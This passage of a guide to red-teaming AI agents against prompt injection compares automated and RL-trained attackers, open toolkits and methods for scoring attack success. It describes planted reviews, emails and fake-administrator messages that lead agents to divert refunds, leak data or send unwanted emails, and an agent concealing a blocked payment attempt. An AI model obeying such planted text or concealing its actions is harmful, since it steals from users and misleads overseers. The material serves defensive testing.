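Damianakis and Psounis ran these versions on 949 AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and on 97 with Claude Haiku 5.5. In the Qwen tests, they gave PIMiner and the trained attacker Climbing the Hill about as much computing power as AutoPI's full procedure used.

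| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Qwen3.6-35B scenarios broken | Haiku 5.5 scenarios broken, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, seed only | 1 | 10.4% | 4 |
| AutoPI, seed and sweep | 133 | 24.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, full procedure | 529 | 42.9% | 6 |
| AutoPI, reworking the seed | 601 | 68.2% | 6 |
| PIMiner | 32 (50 to 200 on Haiku) | 57.3% | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 (100 on Haiku) | 84.1% | 5 |

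On Qwen, extra attempts clearly helped. Reworking the seed did much better than the full procedure, because AgentDojo's template was a good starting point for AgentDojo's scenarios. The sweep is mainly meant to find many different kinds of working attack, which the success rate doesn't measure. The same template did worse on IPI Arena, where it broke none of the 41 scenarios by itself. With 529 attempts each, reworking it broke 12 and the full procedure broke 14. The refund agent is a new target with no proven template, so the shop should start with a sweep.

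The Haiku results are much harder to interpret. Hundreds of extra attempts added only two scenarios to the four that a single old template had broken. AutoPI's lead of one scenario over its closest rivals is too small to show that it is the better attacker. It is also unclear whether Haiku resists nearly everything or all these attackers, which used open models to write their attacks, were too weak to break it. Damianakis and Psounis did not test stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 because of cost.

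### What an attempt costs

On the researchers' own machines, AutoPI used about 0.6 GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one AI chip) per attempt on AgentDojo. Including training, AutoDojo used 2.9, Climbing the Hill at least 4.7 and PIMiner about 14.5. AutoPI needs little compute because its attacker writes one short line at a time, while PIMiner's produces about ten thousand tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per attempt.

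At that rate the shop could run the full procedure on all 18 of its scenarios, at most 9,522 attempts, in about 1.6 GPU-hours. But these figures assume that the tester runs every model on its own hardware. If the shop rents its agent's model, it also pays for each run of the agent. At a hypothetical 5 cents per run, AutoPI's maximum of 529 attempts would cost about $26 per scenario and PIMiner's 32 would cost $1.60, not counting the cost of the attacking model. For an expensive agent, an attacker that uses more computation per attempt but makes fewer attempts may be cheaper.

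### Open-source toolkits

Most teams would not build an attacker from scratch. Like Singapore's Project Moonshot, the three toolkits below run tests against a system the user connects. They differ in how much of an agent they can test.

PyRIT is Microsoft's set of Python components for programmers. It includes connections to targets, tools that disguise or translate prompts, attack methods such as PAIR and TAP, and scorers. It can also place an attack in a file or web page and then prompt another system to process it, which is close to what the shop needs for its reviews and order notes.

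Nvidia's garak sends large sets of mostly ready-made attacks to a model or web address and checks the replies for signs of failure. The attacks include direct jailbreaks and instructions hidden inside documents. Garak is a quick way to run the fixed lists, but it has the weaknesses described above. It also mainly examines the reply text, so an agent that sent a refund to the wrong card could pass if its reply was polite.

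Promptfoo writes tests to fit a description of the application. The shop could describe its refund rules and get attacks aimed at them, including attempts to misuse tools, reach other customers' data or plant instructions in content the agent reads. Promptfoo can also rewrite failed attacks over several turns. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company that makes Promptfoo. The code is open, so outsiders can check how the tests work, but a shop whose agent runs on an OpenAI model should tell anyone relying on the results who owns the tool. Promptfoo generates some attacks on its own servers unless the user turns that off, so the description should not include real customer data.

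The shop still has to write software that connects any of these tools to its test environment and checks the outcome there. Without that check, the tool will mostly test the agent's descriptions of its actions.

### When an untrained attacker is enough

An untrained attacker is enough as long as it keeps breaking the agent. If AutoPI's sweep causes three diverted refunds in the test shop, the developers already have failures to fix, and a stronger attacker would only find more. An untrained attacker is also enough for retests after small changes, because it can start on a new version of the agent immediately.

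An untrained attacker may also be enough for the final test if a successful attack could do little harm. Suppose the payment system only sends money to the original card, blocks refunds above $100 without approval and limits how many refunds an account can get. A wrongly issued refund would then cost the shop a small, known sum. The tester should check those limits separately by giving the agent the attacker's goal as a direct request.

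Searching with an untrained attacker is not enough when it finds almost nothing and a single success would be serious, as with an email that exposes a customer's address. The contest results show that people can find attacks that a search misses. Before paying for human testers or a trained attacker, the shop can use a stronger attacking model, check that the model isn't refusing to write attacks, and split the 500 attempts in its threat model into several fresh searches instead of one long one. Nasr and colleagues expected fresh starts to help their own search, because its results varied a lot from run to run. If the attacks still fail, the shop should use a different kind of attacker to test emails and other actions it can't undo.

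## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and how they compare with human testers

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model, making it more likely to write the kinds of text that worked before. Without this training, the attacker starts every test with the same abilities, however many agents it has already broken. Training can produce a much stronger attacker, but it is expensive and depends on some early attacks succeeding.

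### How an attacker learns

To train an attacker against the refund agent, the shop would repeat these steps thousands of times:

1. The attacking model receives a scenario and writes a group of attacks, say eight versions of a kettle review.
2. The agent handles the same customer request eight times, each time with a different review.
3. A program checks each outcome. A review that made the agent email out a stranger's address earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
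4. The training software adjusts the attacking model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. Text like the successful reviews becomes more likely, and text like the failures becomes less likely.

Several of the attackers below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attack by subtracting its group's average reward from its own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight reviews work, the average is 0.25, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

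Against a strong target, every attack fails in nearly every group. When each attack has a probability *s* of success, a group of *K* attacks contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*. For groups of eight, that probability is about 57% if one attack in ten works, but 0.8% if one in a thousand does. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the extreme case, in which the attacker never succeeds, the cold-start problem.

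### Getting the first successes

One solution is to train on an easy target and a hard one together. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) does this with RL-Hammer, an attacker built from a small open model. With plain GRPO, the attacker learned to break an undefended model about 60% of the time, but it almost never broke commercial models with defences. Training on the easy target first and then switching also failed, because the attacker had already specialised in tricks that worked only on the easy target. When it trained on both at once, with partial reward for breaking either one, some tricks carried over to the hard target before the attacker became too specialised.

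AutoInject, described in *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), instead gives credit for near misses. A second model compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work. That estimate becomes part of the reward, so eight failed reviews no longer all score the same. The estimate can be wrong, so the method gives it less weight as real successes appear. AutoInject trains separately on each pair of user task and attacker goal, with at most 260 runs of the agent per pair, which makes it closer to a search than RL-Hammer is.

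AutoInject can also reward attacks that still let the agent complete the user's task. GPT-5-nano completed 90% of users' tasks under these attacks, compared with 80% without an attack. A shop therefore can't rely on customer complaints to reveal an attack, because customers may still get the help they asked for.

The attacker may also be another agent, such as a customer's AI assistant that negotiates with the refund agent by email. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) describes Slingshot, an attacker with no tools that was trained to persuade a larger agent to misuse the tools it has. Slingshot trained against two versions of the larger agent, one of which had extra instructions to watch for security problems. A judge model also gave partial reward for attacks that made sense but failed. On the hardest tasks held back from training, Slingshot succeeded 67% of the time, against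 1.7% for the baseline.

Yin and colleagues used RL-Hammer's approach against two newer OpenAI models from July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and it never succeeded. They then trained a small attacker on a curriculum of increasingly resistant targets, starting with GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. Before each stage, they checked whether the attacker could already break the next target at least occasionally. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, it failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts. After further training on Luna, 1.9% of its attempts against Terra worked, which was enough for training to continue.

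Yin and colleagues report ASR@10, the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once in ten attempts. This rate depended heavily on the first target in the training curriculum. An attacker that started on GPT-5-nano reached 87.5% against Luna, while one that started on the weaker GPT-4o mini reached 1.4%.

| Attacker | How it gets early successes | Test | Success rate by target |
|---|---|---|---|
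| RL-Hammer | Trains on an easy and a hard target together | InjecAgent, 100 test cases | GPT-4o 98%, GPT-5 72%, Claude 4 Sonnet 77% |
| AutoInject | Rewards attacks that look better than the best so far | AgentDojo, up to 260 runs per pair | Gemini 2.5 Flash 58%, GPT-5-nano 11.5%, Meta-SecAlign-70B 21.9% |
| Slingshot | Trains on two versions of the target and rewards coherent failures | Conversations between agents, based on AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-32B 67%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 56%, Meta-SecAlign-8B 39.2% |
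| Climbing the Hill | Trains on a series of harder targets | AgentDyn, ten attempts | GPT-5.6 Luna 93.8%, GPT-5.6 Terra 45% |

These rates can't be used to rank the four attackers because the tests, targets and numbers of attempts all differ. AgentDojo's ready-made templates succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash at most 23.6% of the time, compared with AutoInject's 58%.

The Climbing the Hill attacker also changed its style as the targets got harder. The version trained on GPT-4o mini wrote in capitals and ordered the agent to drop the user's task. Later versions kept the task and presented the attacker's goal as a routine step within it. A filter that looks for hostile or urgent wording would probably miss a courier remark in that style, and a member of staff might miss it too.

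### Reusing a trained attacker

Few developers would train their own attacker, so it matters whether an attacker trained on other models works on theirs. Without further training, the attacker from Climbing the Hill broke 47.3% of scenarios on GPT-6 Luna and 95.4% on a fast version of DeepSeek V4, each within ten attempts. It broke 7.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against Sol, so it is unclear how much higher that figure would be with such training.

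More training on a new target can make an attacker much more effective. It raised the attacker's ASR@10 against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 from 35.5% to 82.3%. The improved attacker then succeeded in 73.9% of scenarios on Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injections.

But the attacker released with the same method rarely broke Claude Haiku 5.5 in the comparison by Damianakis and Psounis described earlier. It wrote all its attacks in advance rather than adjusting them to Haiku's responses. A tester who downloads a trained attacker should therefore treat a low success rate with caution, especially if the agent's model is unlike any the attacker trained on.

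### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI has far more computing power than university researchers and can inspect the internals of its own models. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used both advantages to test the agent in Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click, type and read pages for its user.

The Atlas attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. Before it commits to an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions it predicts for the browser agent. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again several times. OpenAI expects this access to keep its attacker ahead of outsiders' attackers, because outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning.

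In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead.

OpenAI says the attacker could get an agent to carry out harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Those new strategies are relevant to the comparison with human testers, but OpenAI gave no success rates for the attacker or the testers.

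### How GPT-Red trained

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends the same approach to many kinds of agent. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5, then its best model, using about as much computing power as it had for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls this the largest published safety training run of its kind.

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. In each round, the software picks a task, a defending model, an attacker's goal and an entry point for the attack, such as one email or search result. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender then continues its task with the final attack in place.

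GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Without the second condition, the defender could learn to refuse everything. For jailbreaks, which have no single forbidden tool call to check, the reward depends on how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible.

The attacker and defender then both learn from the round. In OpenAI's smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and only later produced more complex attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning.

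When OpenAI ran self-play against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, because beating its only opponent didn't require more variety. OpenAI therefore added many defenders with different strengths, which rewarded the attacker for finding each one's particular weakness. In one check with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

Other researchers have also trained attackers and defenders together. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that this is difficult because training has to improve several properties of both models at once.

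### What GPT-Red broke

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a copy of IPI Arena, the public contest described earlier, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. According to OpenAI, it succeeded on 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers.

The vending-machine test described earlier was closer to a real attack, because GPT-Red didn't know exactly which model and software ran the live agent. GPT-Red succeeded with a message that used fake details to appear to come from a trusted administrator. A shop could prevent this particular trick by checking the sender's identity outside the model.

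In a third test, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent, Codex, that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red had ten tasks that each involved making the agent leak data, and it could choose their order and apply lessons from one to the next. No human testers took part, but OpenAI gave an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same tools for comparison and ran each attacker three times. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Because both attackers had the same access to the target, this is the best evidence that the training itself helped.

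### Was the comparison with people fair?

The 84% and 13% come from very different conditions. The human contestants made over 271,000 attempts, according to Dziemian and colleagues, or about 584 each. If the attempts were spread evenly over the 13 models and 41 released scenarios, each person would have made roughly one attempt on each combination of model and scenario, and all the contestants together about 500.

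| | Human contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 584 each, across 13 models | Repeated trials on the target before each final attack |
| Information | The whole conversation, the agent's tool calls and the exact action to cause | The scenario and goal, plus feedback from each trial |
| Earlier practice | Their own experience | A very large training run against OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 |

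The feedback GPT-Red received from trials during training could be unusually detailed, sometimes including the target's full trajectory and often the probabilities the target assigned to each token. GPT-Red had also encountered OpenAI's models before the contest, though not the contest's scenarios.

GPT-5.5's results suggest that part of GPT-Red's lead over the human testers came from repeated access to the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write an attack without trying it on the target, and much better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red did better still. People with the same access and enough time might have closed some of the gap. OpenAI does not report giving the human testers and GPT-Red the same number of hours or attempts.

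It is also unclear what the 13% measures. OpenAI's announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while the paper refers to average attack success rates. If it is an average over individual human attacks, the share of scenarios that at least one contestant broke could be far higher.

That distinction would help reconcile the result with the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, in which the participants together beat an untrained search, but most individuals who tried every scenario did not. A large group can succeed because one member has the right idea. GPT-Red may well be better than a typical tester and still miss attacks that a few hundred people would find.

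Automated attackers also outperformed human testers in an experiment by Wei and colleagues that gave both the same number of queries. But equal query limits favour software, because a person may spend an hour thinking about one attempt.

OpenAI's tests of the safeguards on GPT-5.6 provide a less direct comparison. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It combined reinforcement learning with two kinds of search. Before OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the best attack it found let GPT-5.6 Sol solve 10% of the tasks in a test of hacking ability.

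The UK's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Its testers had far more information than an ordinary attacker, including the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that monitored for misuse. The result shows that a very large automated search can miss weaknesses that a different team finds quickly. It isn't clear evidence that people do better than automated attackers, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the institute's testers worked by hand or used software.

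A shop could run a fairer comparison on its own agent by giving a human tester and an automated attacker the same six scenarios, the same view of the agent's tool calls and the same amount of money to spend, then counting the scenarios in which each succeeded. The scenarios in which only one succeeded are the most useful result, because they show what the shop would miss without that one.

### What people still contribute

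People set the attacker's goals. For GPT-Red, OpenAI also specified where it could attack and limited what it could change. OpenAI warns that its result doesn't mean GPT-Red is always better than human testers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

In the refund shop, a person might notice that the $100 approval rule applies to each refund but not to the total for an order. A customer could then ask for three $95 refunds on a $285 coffee machine, none of which would need staff approval. An automated attacker could exploit this too, but only if someone had defined the combined payment as a success. The shop's current scenarios test for refunds on orders that are too old, so running them would not reveal the problem.

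Someone also has to check that the attacker's successes are real, because training rewards anything that satisfies the checker, including attacks that exploit its flaws. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the target was told not to output certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checker counted as a violation. Similarly, an attack on the refund agent could be scored as producing a "fraudulent email" because the agent linked to the courier's real tracking page, which nobody had added to the list of allowed sites.

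Human testers are also useful where a trained attacker has had little training. GPT-Red trained less on images, attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks than on single planted texts. A dishonest customer who falsely claims a kettle is broken, sends a photo and argues over five emails combines all three. It makes sense for the shop to spend its human testing time on customers' emails and leave most testing of gift messages and reviews to software.

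### Cost, repetition and danger

The cost of training an attacker varies widely. Slingshot used 156 A100 GPU-hours, while OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks used about 4,500 times as many. At a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour, the first would cost $312 and the second about $1.4 million.

Running the target can cost more than training a small attacker. RL-Hammer's published settings (310 attacker goals, eight attacks on each and 40 passes through the data) require about 99,000 runs of each target. At the 5 cents per run assumed earlier, the shop would pay nearly $5,000 just to run its agent. AutoInject would need at most 4,680 runs for all 18 of the shop's scenarios, or $234, but the shop would have to train it again for every new scenario. RL-Hammer's higher cost makes sense for a company that tests many agents or releases a new version every few weeks.

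The tendency to overuse one successful attack is harder to fix. RL-Hammer often added the same opening and closing sentences to every goal, so a tester could have copied those sentences and used them without the attacking model. Slingshot could hold long conversations but mostly learned short, instruction-like messages. When Wen and colleagues rewarded variety, the attacker changed capital letters or added irrelevant text. If the shop blocks one such pattern and the success rate falls to zero, the agent may still be vulnerable to attacks that the attacker never learned.

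OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that criminals can't use the abilities GPT-Red gained in training. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous to share, so outsiders can't use it to test their own agents or repeat its comparison with human testers.

Academic researchers have been more open. Yin and colleagues published their code, and Nellessen and Kachman released their trained model after contacting the companies whose models it could attack. These attackers are small enough to run on modest hardware. That helps fraudsters as much as it helps a shop with little money for testing, particularly since the attacks often work on models that the attacker was not trained against.

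If the shop trains an attacker model on its own agent, the attacker becomes a specialised tool for stealing from the shop. Only the testers should have access to it, and it should run only in the test environment, with no route to the live inbox or review page.

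## Scoring attacks and stating how often the agent fails

The refund shop's test may produce 9,000 trajectories. The shop then has to decide which attacks succeeded and use the count to estimate how often the agent fails. A mistake at either step can make the agent look safer or less safe than it is.

### What counts as a success

Whether an attack succeeded depends on what the tester scores. Suppose a courier's remark tells the agent to send a refund to a new card. The agent calls the refund tool with the new card number, but the payment system rejects it. The agent then refunds the customer's own card and writes that the refund went through without a problem.

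| What the tester scores | Verdict on this run | What this score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| End state of the shop's data | Failed, because the money reached the right card | Harmful steps that a safeguard blocked or the agent later undid |
| Individual tool calls | Partly succeeded, because the agent tried to pay the wrong card | Harm in the wording of an email |
| Whole trajectory | Partly succeeded, and the courier remark was the cause | Little, but it takes longest to check and reviewers may disagree |
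| Final reply, compared with the log | The agent hid the attempt from the customer | Whether any harm followed |

The shop should base its main attack success rate on the end state, because that shows whether anyone lost money or data. It should also count blocked attempts. If planted text makes the agent try to pay a wrong card 40 times and the payment system stops all 40, the success rate is zero, but only the payment system is preventing theft. A careless update to that system could let such payments through.

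### Programs, model judges and people

A program is the best way to score anything that leaves a trace in the shop's data. It can check 9,000 payment logs quickly and apply the same rule every time, but the rule may be wrong. For the experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff fixed various bugs in AgentDojo's ready-made scenarios.

Programs are also poor at detecting meaning. A check that searches outgoing emails for a customer's exact address will miss "the house with the green door opposite the station". A model judge might catch it. This is a language model that receives the trajectory and written criteria, then returns a verdict, usually with reasons.

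*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated judge with human reviewers on an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of test conversations, the automated judge caught 2 of the 9 recurring faults that people found. In a batch of 100, it passed every conversation, while people confirmed 23 defects.

The model judge did detect many such faults. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about errors in confirming orders or tracking the cart. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it marked 113 of the 114 as problems with brand voice. The check that could block a release did not use the form, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

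The judge did worst on faults that appear only across several messages, such as when a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms an order containing dairy. In the refund shop, a false claim in a customer's first email might lead to an undue refund in the fourth. The shop should therefore show its judge the whole trajectory, list all six attacker goals on the scoring form, and confirm that a bad verdict fails the run.

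Another option is to use several model judges. In *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026), each judge takes a different perspective and is asked to cite the turns that support its verdict, and the judges vote again if they disagree. The citations make a verdict easier for a person to check, but judges built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

People can settle cases that the other methods get wrong, but reading 9,000 trajectories at five minutes each would take 750 hours. They also disagree with one another. The shop could sensibly run the program on every trajectory, use a model judge for the text of emails, and have people read disputed cases and a sample of the rest.

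### What the safety institutes found about judges

The international network of AI safety institutes compared model judges with people in its third joint testing exercise, the largest it had run. The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led the part on hacking. The exercise dates from mid-2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), so its success rates are weak evidence about current models.

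To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two unnamed agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user's request was honest, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction. A third group had honest requests that were vague or risky, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. Two other models judged each full trajectory. People also judged it, using a separate sheet that did not show the models' verdicts.

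*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. In one case, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In another, a judge recognised that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded the result as an outright refusal.

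The judges may do better on prompt injection. In Farsi, one judge disagreed with people on 4% of the tasks with a malicious instruction in a file or page, compared with 43.5% of the vague or risky requests. This is one judge in one language, but the difference is plausible because it is easier to decide whether an agent sent money to an attacker than whether it handled a vague request safely enough.

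Trajectories also revealed failures that the end state alone would not have shown. In Farsi, agents often completed only part of a harmful task because they could not operate the translated tools. The Canadian team that analysed these runs expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve. Some agents pointed out that a request was unsafe but carried it out anyway. For the worst combination of agent and language, 16% of trajectories had some mismatch between the agent's reasoning, actions and final reply.

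The agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average, but these figures don't measure resistance to attack alone, because an agent also failed if it refused an honest request or could not complete one. Each agent tried each task only once. The people scoring the attempts sometimes disagreed about what was harmful, so the judge was not always wrong when its score differed from a person's.

Based on the exercise, Seah and colleagues recommend making judging easier by defining success and failure clearly for each kind of scenario. France's institute also noticed that the judges had to work out what kind of task each one was, which the testers already knew. The refund shop can avoid this by telling its judge which text is planted and what the attacker wants, so that the judge only has to decide whether the attack worked.

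### How judge errors distort the success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it does not flag. When few attacks succeed, a judge with specificity slightly below 100% can raise more false alarms than there are successful attacks.

Suppose the shop's judge flags 4% of runs and has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. It therefore wrongly flags 3% of failed attacks, which is its false positive rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a standard correction:

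true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the shop, this is (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 1.1%. The judge flags 40 of every 1,000 runs, but only about 10 of those are real successes. It also misses about one real success.

The result depends heavily on how accurately the shop has measured its judge's error rates. With 96% specificity the corrected rate would be zero, and with 98% it would be 2.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If people had checked the judge on 500 failed attacks and 100 successful ones, the 95% interval for the shop's 9,000 runs would be from zero to about 2.8%. Checking 5,000 failed attacks would narrow it to between 0.4% and 1.9%. Running the agent more often would barely narrow it, because most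 of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error rates.

It would take less work for a person to read every flagged run. At five minutes each, reading all 360 would take 30 hours and remove the false alarms. The judge would still miss about ten successful attacks among the other 8,640 runs, too few for a small random sample to find reliably. The shop should therefore also test the judge on known breaches. It can create some by asking the agent directly to do what the attacker wants, although these may be easier for the judge to detect than real attacks.

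False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of failed attacks, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 failed attacks is 78%. After 500 failed attacks, a false alarm is almost certain, so the judge would report nearly every scenario as broken.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in jailbreak tests. Measured against 6,642 human labels, four common judges were on average only slightly better than chance. False alarms especially inflated the measured success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. The study labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, so its cases were unusually hard. They were also chatbot answers, which are harder to score than a payment log.

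A correction measured on one agent may not work for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to exam questions. In one subject, using the same correction for both models made the weaker one look better, with apparently high confidence. The shop could make the same mistake when comparing two versions of its agent. Suppose the new version writes longer emails, which lower the judge's specificity from 97% to 95%. If the true success rate stayed at 1.1%, the old correction would give 3.4%, and the shop might reject a version that was no worse.

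### One attempt or a thousand

The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed, while ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the shop makes five attempts in each of its 18 scenarios and nine succeed, all in the same three scenarios, the ASR per attempt is 10% and ASR@5 is 17%.

Testers also need a rule for invalid attempts. Suppose an attacker makes 500 attempts and 15 succeed, but in 200 attempts the agent never opens the planted review. The success rate is 3% of all attempts but 5% of the 300 that could have worked. The shop should report both the number of invalid attempts and the success rate without them.

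If every attempt at a scenario has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Even a 0.05% chance per attempt gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.9995^1000). An average over scenarios also doesn't show how the weakness is spread across them. In the table below, two agents have the same ASR per attempt over the 18 scenarios.

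| | Weakness spread evenly | Weakness in one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Average ASR per attempt | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| ASR per attempt in the weakest scenario | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Chance that this scenario breaks within 1,000 attempts | 39% | 99.99% |
| Expected ASR@1,000 | 39%, or about 7 scenarios | 5.6%, or 1 scenario |

The second agent has the lower ASR@1,000, but an attacker who finds its weak scenario will almost certainly succeed. The shop therefore needs a result for every scenario as well as the averages.

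CAISI's hijacking experiment showed this kind of unevenness. Working with red-teamers from the UK's institute, the team developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others it had held back. The attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking suites, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know the target's environment in detail.

CAISI then examined five of the attacker's goals separately. They ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between goals. Running a malicious script worked often and could do great damage. Stealing files worked less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because a single success could be very harmful.

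When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, nearly all of them would have worked at least once. The chance of success must therefore have varied widely between combinations of attack and task. A single run isn't enough, because results can vary between attempts at the same task. In the joint exercise's hacking tests, one agent had mixed results across its ten attempts on 45 of the 79 tasks in one benchmark, and the other agent did on 39.

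CAISI repeated the same attacks, whereas an automated search usually changes the text each time. The shop needs both kinds of test. When its search finds a review that works as an attack, it should rerun that review 20 times on fresh copies of the shop. The first success may have been lucky, so the estimate of the attack's reliability should come only from the reruns.

When a search stops at the first success, a scenario that breaks on the second attempt adds only two attempts to the total, while one that resists adds 500. The ASR per attempt then mostly reflects the resistant scenarios. Reporting ASR@k for several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 500 attempts, is more informative.

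### What zero successes show

Suppose the shop generates 60 attacks for each scenario by the same random procedure, runs each one once, and none of the 1,080 attacks works. The true success rate could still be above zero, so the shop should report an upper bound. The 95% bound is the success rate at which all 1,080 attacks would fail only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^1080 = 0.05 gives about 0.28%, and dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same figure. To lower the bound to 0.05%, the shop would need about 6,000 runs with no successful attacks.

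This bound applies to the average over all 18 scenarios. Each scenario had only 60 runs, so its own bound is 4.9%. Either agent in the table above would have a 58% chance of completing this test without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every successful attack. If it catches 90% of them, the bound rises from 0.28% to 0.31%. If it catches only 22%, the share of recurring faults caught in the coffee agent's first batch, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

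If the judge flags nothing, the shop should check that it is working, because a judge with 97% specificity should wrongly flag about 32 of 1,080 failed attacks. The correction formula also fails in this case, giving an impossible rate of −3.4%. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude, about the coffee agent, that no correction can recover the true failure rate when a check flags nothing.

Even with perfect scoring, the bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. An attacker who learns from the agent's responses can succeed much more often. In CAISI's experiment, a confidence interval around the old attack's 11% success rate would not have predicted the new attack's 81%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants in the IPI Arena found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models.

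Adaptive search also breaks the assumption of independence, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. After a poor start, later failures add little evidence. Counting whole searches is safer than counting attempts. If the shop runs ten fresh searches of 50 attempts each on one scenario and all ten fail, the 95% upper bound on the next search's chance of success is 26%. This bound requires independence between searches, but not between attempts within a search. It covers only the techniques that this attacker would try.

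### Forecasting failures too rare to see

One planted review might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of working and another a one-in-a-billion chance. If the shop runs each once, both will probably fail and look equally harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure these small chances and use them to forecast failures in a much larger number of prompts:

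1. Collect a sample of prompts like those the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate each prompt's chance of causing the bad behaviour, either by running it many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest chances and fit a line to show how the highest chance grows with the number of prompts.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

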